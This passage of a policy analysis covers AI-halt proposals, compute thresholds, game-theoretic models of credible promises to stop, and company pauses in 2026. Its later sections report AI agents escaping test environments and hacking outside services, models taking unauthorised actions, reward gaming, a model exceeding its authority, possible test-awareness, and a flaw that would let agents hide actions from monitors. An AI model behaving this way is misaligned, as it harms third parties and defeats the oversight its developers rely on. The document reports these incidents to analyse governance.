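A system's capabilities make it dangerous, so it is natural to base the prohibition on them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this beforehand. A regulator who waits to test the finished model may discover the violation only after the dangerous system exists. Some capabilities also cannot be tested directly. For example, evaluators cannot let a system try to overthrow humanity to see whether it could, so they would have to infer the answer from weaker evidence.

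Scher and colleagues get around this with a legal presumption. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats any unauthorised development that breaks the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to prove that the developer broke a limit, not what the system could do or what the developer wanted.

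### Drawing the line by computation

Most of those limits are on training compute. New training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site.

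Existing models have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP of further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP of training, and many of their developers had published the weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, but they think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so training it again from scratch would be illegal. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit low enough that current methods would not produce dangerous systems, with some margin for better methods. They describe their numbers as guesses, but even a guessed number prevents some disputes about what a treaty means. They cite the 1974 treaty that limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests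 to 150 kilotons.

Other compute thresholds are much higher because crossing them has milder consequences. Crossing the European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk brings extra duties but no prohibition. A Senate bill, S.2938, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the summary on the legislation tracker Congress Docket. Aguirre would limit both a network's training and the speed at which it runs. The speed limit also covers the extra computing power that users can give a finished model.

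The 16-chip rule is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. At 16-bit precision, an H100 can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Sixteen chips would then perform about 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second, reaching 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and 10^24 FLOP in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use, which gives 7.3 days and two years. On either estimate, people with unmonitored chips could easily exceed the level that requires approval, but they would need years to reach the prohibited level.

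These times get shorter as algorithms improve. The computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, or by a factor of 27 in three years. The table uses the slower estimate for the chips.

| Training compute | What the threshold does | Time on 16 H100s now | Time to reach the same capability after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Draft treaty requires approval | 18 days | 16 hours |
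| 10^23 FLOP | Draft treaty bans further training of existing models | 6 months | 7 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty bans new training | 5 years | 67 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumes systemic risk | 50 years | 22 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | S.2938 counts the system as advanced | 500 years | 18 years |

After three years, a violator using chips that nobody monitors could match in about ten weeks what 10^24 FLOP achieves today. The run would use about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would no longer break the treaty's absolute limit, but it would still need approval. A little over a year later, the same capability would take less than 10^22 FLOP, and the run would be legal without approval.

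The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models, and the 67-day figure is very sensitive to it. The figure would be about seven and a half months if efficiency only doubled each year, and less than two days if it rose tenfold. Progress is also uneven. The same study estimated that a single invention, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

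A treaty that limited computation might slow the search for better algorithms even if it did not restrict research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some methods show their value only in large runs. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, and AI systems that did research themselves could speed the search up again.

A regulator could respond by lowering the thresholds every year. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, maintaining the same protection would require lowering the 16-chip limit to a single H100 after about two and a half years, and the limit would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

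### Drawing the line by type of research

For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Besides steady progress and sudden jumps, they worry that someone will find a way to build AI with far less computation than today's neural networks need, which would make limits on chips nearly useless.

The draft would restrict research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computation needed to train it. It would also restrict research on training a model across scattered, unmonitored computers and on improving the design and manufacture of AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research is prohibited and which is controlled, meaning that researchers could do it under monitoring. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling,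 would remain legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

This is a severe restriction on scientific freedom, and Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. The closest precedent they cite is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. They acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. AI research would also be harder to restrict without damage, because while bomb designs have few peaceful uses, a more efficient training method could help almost everyone who works with AI, including people who build medical tools.

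A halt could also restrict alignment research. Much of that research involves changing how developers train models, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more capable. If the technical body banned such methods, the halt would slow the research it was meant to allow time for. If the body allowed them, developers could present capabilities work as safety work.

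The draft is also vague about what it forbids. A scientist may not know whether an experiment will "significantly" improve AI until she has done it. Small improvements also compound, so 25 successive efficiency gains of 10%, none of them dramatic, make training more than ten times as efficient. The draft's definition of AI may also be too broad. Scher and colleagues admit that it needs refinement to exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers.

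The technical body could reduce the uncertainty by answering researchers' questions and publishing its decisions, as the American agency responsible for nuclear secrets does. Researchers would then know what was legal. But officials would have wide discretion over a science, and researchers would have to reveal their ideas to ask about them.

The case for restricting research depends on how long the halt should last. For a pause of one or two years, governments could offset the expected algorithmic progress by setting compute limits three to nine times lower at the start, though a sudden breakthrough could still make those limits too high. A decade-long halt without research restrictions would need limits about 59,000 times lower, which would affect ordinary computing. Unless algorithmic progress slows by itself, a halt lasting decades would therefore require either limits on what some scientists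 may study or surveillance of a very large number of computers.

### Four hard cases

The table shows how each kind of limit would apply to four difficult cases. It uses the definitions in the Sanders and Casar bill for capability limits and the draft treaty for the others.

| Case | Capability | Training compute | Type of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained with a new method | Caught only if it proves superhuman | Legal below 10^22 FLOP | Inventing the method is probably prohibited |
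| Large model for one scientific task | Legal unless it could disempower humanity | Illegal above 10^24 FLOP without an exception | Legal |
| Existing model given much more computing power at use | Possibly caught | Legal | Mostly legal |
| Automated AI researcher | Unclear under the general definition | Legal if the model already exists | Its prohibited work is illegal but hard to find |

Suppose someone invents a method that needs only 5 × 10^21 FLOP to match the capability of a 10^24 FLOP model. Sixteen H100s could finish the run in about nine days without needing permission. The list of approved methods would forbid the new technique only in runs above 10^22 FLOP, so only the research limits could stop this one. Those limits would also have to take effect before the inventor told others, since a published method is as hard to recall as published weights.

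Compute limits can also forbid large scientific models that come no closer to general intelligence. A system that only predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, may need more than 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could exempt medical technology or other work it considered safe, but it would then have to judge how narrow a model is. A model trained on biology papers as well as protein data may learn to answer general questions. Narrow models can also be dangerous. Casar has said that the bill would immediately halt AI capabilities for developing biochemical weapons, a danger that does not require superintelligence.

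The draft treaty counts computation as training only if it changes the model's weights, so a company could give an existing model a hundred times as much computing power for each answer without any of it counting towards the limit, however much the results improved. The bill's summary might cover the model because someone can "easily" modify it to reach human level, but people could dispute whether extra computing power is a modification. Aguirre's speed limit applies directly to this use, but a company could still run a thousand slower copies that divided the work, so the rule would have to specify when many copies count as one system.

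An automated AI researcher might be no better than people at law, medicine or most other work, so it could fall outside a definition of superintelligence that requires outperforming people in most domains. Casar says the bill still targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Such a rule would need to distinguish a system that replaces researchers from one that helps them write code, and the difference is mostly a matter of degree.

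The draft treaty's research ban would cover work done by an automated researcher as well as by people. But Scher and colleagues expect research limits to be enforceable partly because few people have the necessary skills, probably only thousands or tens of thousands. A developer with a capable model could run thousands of copies as researchers, none of which would appear on a list of scientists. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially speeding up the creation of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar claimed in September 2026 that AI models can now automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, governments would already have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

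## Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

A government will keep to a limit on AI development only if it expects its rivals to do the same, however precisely the limit is worded. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is hard if both men want it. Governments have the same difficulty. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China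 might carry on.

All three men may have been sincere, meaning that they intended to keep their promises. But people can make a sincere promise that everyone expects them to break. A promise is a credible commitment if others can believe it because they would see a breach, or because a breach would be impossible or would harm whoever made the promise.

### Why sincerity is not enough

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but the victim could identify him to the police. The victim promises to stay silent, and both would be better off if the kidnapper believed him. The kidnapper doesn't, because the victim will have no reason to keep his word once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper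 could then blackmail him, so the victim would have a reason to stay silent and the kidnapper could let him go.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government can struggle to make a believable promise even if its goals never change. In one of their examples, a government that does not want houses on a flood plain announces that it will not build dams to protect them. People build there anyway, because they expect the government to find it best to protect the houses once they exist. A government that announces a ten-year halt on AI development may likewise find in the sixth year that a rival is catching up and that resuming looks better than waiting. If its rivals can foresee this, they will doubt the promise in the first year. Developers could similarly doubt a promise to lift the halt once researchers meet the safety conditions, since officials might then prefer to tighten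 those conditions.

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that commitment problems can cause wars. A state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later, so a rival may prefer to fight now. Superintelligence could shift power faster than any earlier technology. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could promise not to trample its adversaries if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. The paper concludes that such a promise would be hard to make credible to adversaries who were very confident that America would both gain the advantage and use it, but easier if they were unsure, which the paper considers more realistic. This promise is about how AI is used, not about stopping its development, but a state that expects the winner to trample it has more reason to race.

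### Two games and the promises they need

Two simple games with invented payoffs show what a promise to stop has to achieve. In each game, two states choose whether to stop or race towards superintelligence, and neither knows the other's choice beforehand.

| What the state and its rival do | Payoff to the state in the assurance game | Payoff to the state in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
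| Both stop | 10 | 10 |
| The state stops, the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| The state races, the rival stops | 8 | 12 |
| Both race | 4 | 4 |

In the assurance game, neither state wants to cheat, because racing alone is worth 8 and mutual restraint is worth 10. But a state that stops alone gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. Stopping is better only if p is above 2/3. A state that is 60% sure its rival will stop expects 6 from stopping and 6.4 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both stopped. If its rival reasons the same way, both race, as each feared.

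In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Each state gets 10 if both hold back, but a state that races alone gets 12, so it would cheat even if it were certain of its rival's restraint. Reassurance therefore isn't enough, and breaking the promise must have consequences. Suppose the rival detects cheating with probability d and then races too, which reduces the cheater's payoff to 4. The expected payoff from cheating is then 12(1 − d) + 4d, or 12 − 8d. Restraint is at least as good if 10 ≥ 12 − 8d, which means that d must be at least 0.25.

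Inspectors could therefore miss three violations in four and still deter cheating. The requirement is this low because a cheating state gains only 2 if it succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. If racing alone were worth 20, d would have to be at least 0.625. False alarms also raise the requirement. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest state 10% of the time and the agreement then collapsed, restraint would be worth only 9.4, and d would have to be at least about 0.33.

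In a 1997 article about threats, Fearon distinguished between tying hands and sinking costs. A government ties its hands if it arranges to be penalised later for breaking its word, for example by making a public pledge that voters will hold it to. It sinks costs if it spends money now, whatever it does later, for example by mobilising troops. A state in the prisoner's dilemma could tie its hands by depositing a bond worth 3, which it would lose if inspectors caught it racing. Cheating would then be worth 12 − 11d, where d is the detection rate, and a rate of about 18% would be enough to deter it.

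Sunk costs, meaning sacrifices made up front, work less well for a promise to stop. If its rival believes the promise, an honest state gets 10 instead of 4, while a state that plans to cheat gets 12. The cheater gains more from being believed, so it would make any sacrifice that an honest state would make. A sacrifice is reassuring only if it hurts a cheater more than an honest state, as destroying the chips needed for a secret project would.

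### What a shared fear of extinction changes

Both games leave out the possibility that racing kills everyone. Suppose that a catastrophe would lower each state's payoff by 40 and that racing, by one state or both, makes it 10 percentage points more likely. Racing then gives each state an expected loss, c, of 4. This loss turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which racing alone yields 8, mutual racing yields 0, stopping alone yields −4 and mutual restraint still yields 10.

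Each side must still trust the other, because in this version stopping is the better choice only if the rival stops with probability above 4 ÷ (c + 2).

| Added risk of catastrophe | Expected loss, c | Confidence in the rival needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1 | No level is enough |
| 5% | 2 | Certainty only makes stopping as good as racing |
| 10% | 4 | Above 67% |
| 25% | 10 | Above 33% |

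*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) reaches the same result with a more general model. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that builds AGI first gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the expected gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80 = 16 before subtracting the shared loss, so countries have a reason to cooperate only if they put that loss above 16.

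Repeated dealings can make promises more believable, because a state that cheats now loses cooperation later. But Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would end those repeated dealings. In the repeated version of their model, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Cooperation is easier when arrival is unlikely, because the ordinary returns then matter more than the prize of AGI. A promise that is believable while superintelligence seems distant may therefore stop being believable as superintelligence gets closer, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

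Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is already a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that, under those assumptions, a race also risks war between great powers and loss of control over the system, so a state that wants to survive should prefer cooperation.

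*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything, and the size of the catastrophic risk does not affect whether a player waits or deploys. The payoffs above show how this can happen. A state that expects its rival to race gets −c if it stops and 4 − c if it races, so racing is better by 4 however large c is. Fear of a shared catastrophe gives a state a reason to stop only if the state thinks stopping will help prevent it.

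These results assume that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each racer added its own expected loss of c, and c was above 4, a state would do better by stopping even if its rival raced, so it would not need to believe any promise. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if the risk grew when both countries accelerated.

Disagreement about the risk can destroy an agreement that would otherwise hold. If one state puts the added risk at 10% and the other at 2.5%, the sceptical state will race whatever happens, and the worried one, knowing this, will race too. Both can also end up racing when both are worried but neither knows what the other thinks. A state that sees a 40% chance that its rival is a sceptic can be at most 60% confident that the rival will stop, which is below the 67% it needs. Both then race, although each believes the risk is high enough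 to justify stopping. Abraham and colleagues therefore call for mechanisms that create common knowledge of the risk, so that each side knows the other's assessment and knows that its own is understood. They assume in their model that countries already share the same perceptions, so it cannot show how hard it would be to create this common knowledge.

### When knowing a rival's progress is dangerous

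Knowing about a rival can also make things worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much risk developers take in a race that none of them can leave. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

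Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The table applies the paper's formulas to four cases and shows the probability of disaster in each.

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
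|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in all four cases. A team that doesn't know where it stands has only a small chance of changing the result by cutting safety a little, whereas a leader that knows the runner-up is close has to cut safety to stay ahead. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so accepts a 70% chance of disaster, while one with a lead of 1 or more can choose complete safety. More information is generally worse, but in the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, publishing everyone's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own.

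These results depend on several assumptions. The teams choose once and cannot stop or make agreements. The model also sets the value of a disaster at 0, so for a team with an enmity of 1, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. The information in the model is about how capable a team is, not whether it is keeping a promise. The model therefore gives inspectors a reason not to reveal how far a developer has got, but no reason to avoid checking whether the developer has stopped.

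In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop two of these assumptions. In their model, states can pause, and the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers.

According to the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, two equally capable states that expect the winner to take everything and have little uncertainty about the technology (a setting of 0.1 in the model) both race if the loss is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the result depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier. At a setting of 0.2, the cut-offs fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

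Unequal states can get stuck in what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. With the original settings, a leader that would win 88% of the time if both paused prefers to pause, even against a racing rival, once the loss exceeds about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until the loss exceeds about 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. For losses between those values, others can believe the leader's promise to pause but not the laggard's.

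Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence about what states would choose. Polls, for example, don't show how a president would weigh voters' worry against losing to China. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and one of its authors, Aguirre, campaigns for limits on AI.

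### When rivals can watch each other

A state or company can keep a conditional promise only if it can see what the other side is doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that develop at full speed until they stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If news of a stop arrives slowly, the firm that stops falls behind and still faces the risk of disaster its rival creates. If the delay is long enough, both firms can rationally race forever, and disaster is then certain.

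Suppose, in the same model, that each firm suspects its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. If it is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can initially make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. An agreement to stop on the same date would not remove this temptation unless each firm could quickly check that the other had stopped.

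*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium, but racing at full speed regardless of the rival no longer is.

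A firm can also develop a model in secret before releasing it. The thresholds below use the profit, discount and safety-research figures from one of the paper's examples and assume a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If that risk is below 0.5 per unit of time, both firms would rather abandon pacing, and inspection cannot change that. At 0.6, they can sustain pacing only if each learns of the other's secret progress within about 0.09 units of time. At 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.61 units, and at 1 or more they can sustain pacing whatever the delay. Inspection therefore makes the most difference at intermediate levels of risk.

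Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from outside evaluators who work inside them and report on unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals is dangerous, but they let each team choose only once, so a team can use what it learns only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond over time, so each knows that if it secretly speeds up, the other will notice and start racing too. This result depends on both firms knowing how dangerous AI is and how far safety research has progressed, and nobody can yet measure either.

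### Five tests of credibility

The games and models lead to five questions about any institution that asks people to believe a promise to stop.

1. Is a breach visible? In the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 12 for racing alone, cheating has to come to light at least a quarter of the time. The rule must also be clear enough for others to recognise a breach when they see one.

2. Is it visible in time? Suppose that the payoffs build up evenly over the life of a project and that the cheat keeps what it gained before its rival noticed. If the rival notices halfway through, the detection rate has to be at least 50% rather than 25%. If it notices three-quarters of the way through, detection has to be certain, and after that even certain detection does not deter. With superintelligence, discovery after completion might be useless, because the violator could be too powerful to punish.

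3. Who can impose a cost? In the prisoner's dilemma, the victim does so by racing too. A country far behind cannot do this effectively. If its return to the race lowered the cheat's payoff only from 12 to 11, cheating would always be better than the 10 from restraint. Someone else would have to impose the penalty.

4. Will they want to? A threat to resume racing is believable if racing gives the victim 4 and continued restraint gives it 0. But suppose the victim thinks that each racer adds its own expected loss of 5. After a breach, it would expect −5 from staying stopped and −6 from joining the race, so it would not retaliate. A rival that considers the danger small could exploit this. The states most afraid of superintelligence therefore need a penalty that doesn't require them to build it.

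5. Can the promise survive a change of leader? Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational actor, but they acknowledge that a party facing an election may put short-term advantage ahead of the national interest. If each of the next two elections has a 20% chance of producing a leader who would resume the race, the promise has only a 64% chance of lasting through both. That is below the two-thirds that a rival needs in the assurance game, even if the present leader is completely sincere.

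An institution can do fairly well on each test and still fail to deter cheating. Suppose inspectors catch 80% of violations, usually halfway through the project, and the victim then responds half the time. The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2, which is below the 0.25 needed in the prisoner's dilemma, so a party is still better off cheating.

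## What companies and domestic law have achieved so far

A government can inspect, fine or close a company on its own territory, so restraint should be easier to make credible inside one country than between rival states. But in the United States, home of several leading developers, most restraint has so far come from the companies themselves. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into systems without permission. A few months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known safety promise, to stop if its safeguards fell behind.

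### A promise to pause, and its withdrawal

Anthropic made that promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each level with safeguards against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original clause, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

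A conditional promise of this kind requires little of a company until the condition is met, so other companies could easily copy it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. But Anthropic itself decided whether its condition had been met. It wrote the levels, ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said its tests had been much less decisive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also wrote that American politics had turned towards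 competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company also blamed "heightened competition".

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets safety targets that Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports under certain conditions, which Anthropic's models did not yet meet. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. *Anthropic eases AI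 safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed what the company built. To meet its own rules, Anthropic developed filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and switched on a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. After the company changed the policy, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded such pledges are worthless. That conclusion goes too far, given the safeguards the policy produced. Anthropic also made the change openly, before reaching the levels it thought it could not meet. It could have defined those levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but it argued that this would have been worse.

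But none of this helps a rival decide whether to slow down. Anthropic kept the promise while it was manageable and withdrew it when the next stage looked too burdensome. The policy has remained easy to change, and Anthropic lists three further versions between April and the end of May 2026.

OpenAI still has a conditional rule. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI first had to apply the "Critical" requirement in the summer of 2026.

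### The stops of 2026

The companies themselves decided on every stop in the table and on when to resume. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the stage in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

| Period in 2026 | Company | Trigger | What stopped | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Flawed training tasks | All changes to its RL training tasks | About a month |
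| Summer | OpenAI | Agents attacked outside companies | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | The same attack, and signs that a new model was a Critical cyber risk | The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Models entered real systems during security tests | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL tasks | Several weeks for the RL tasks, longer for some |
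| September | OpenAI | A research model reached the internet | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | A model exceeded its authority in internal tests | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | October launch dropped |

The April freeze halted preparation for training rather than training itself. Anthropic's staff were creating training tasks faster than they could check them, and a model that can cheat on its tasks may learn to cheat elsewhere. During the freeze, the company found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use and returned those tasks to use only after repairing them. In February, it had discarded three days of training after a model began gaming its rewards. These details come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, months after the events.

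The first large stop followed an incident in July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four unnamed services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then cleared the workloads one at a time. For two weeks, it paused RL training on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its barriers and monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run stayed on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

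The other trigger was Astra, a model that had taken no part in the attack. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and much of the work on the model stopped until that work could move to more secure systems. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September. It also judged its own safeguards sufficient for release and disclosed that the large run had restarted on 28 August. It reported a test in which an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and Astra may behave differently outside a test if it recognises that it is being tested.

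Anthropic paused some AI training in the summer after three cases in which its models got into real computer systems because an outside tester had left a connection open. The UK AI Security Institute found a fourth case in its own testing. By the end of August most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks were still awaiting staff review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) shows that outsiders learned of the pause only from Anthropic's blog post, after most of it was over.

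OpenAI's September pause has also ended. The company resumed training on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to escape its research systems and found flaws for it to repair. Some of these agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement in which OpenAI said it had found no easy way for them to do so without its monitors noticing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, when training had already been running for 22 days, twice as long as the pause. OpenAI had not promised anyone that it would stay stopped, so restarting broke no agreement. But if a rival had stopped in response, it could have lost three weeks before learning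 that OpenAI had started again.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra from the public is the clearest case of a company giving up a product. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed an account that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority. Withholding it did not erase the weights or necessarily stop OpenAI's researchers from using what they had learned.

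These stops probably slowed AI only slightly. OpenAI's two RL pauses lasted 25 days in total. If its largest training runs double in size every six months, and the pauses delayed that growth by the full 25 days, its largest run on any later date would be about 9% smaller than otherwise. The actual effect was probably smaller, because other research continued and nobody stopped building data centres. The hold on the largest run lasted longer, but OpenAI could do other work in the meantime.

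The stops are better evidence that people can still interrupt present-day systems. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends its task and alerts a person. When OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, the company pages its safety, security and research teams. It expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A September article in Fortune (2026) instead describes this pause as automatic, which matters because an automatic stop works even if the people on duty hesitate. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the use it monitors.

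Such monitoring also has gaps. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous AI behaviour, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. They reported in October that agents could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified this.

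Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the summer pause a good sign. In her view, pacing means companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her comments, adds that nothing guarantees they will take that time. It also reports that several leaders of OpenAI's safety work, including its head of safety systems, had recently left. A policy that depends on particular employees' judgement can change in practice when they leave. tbreak reports that Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's announcement "the case for safety by press release".

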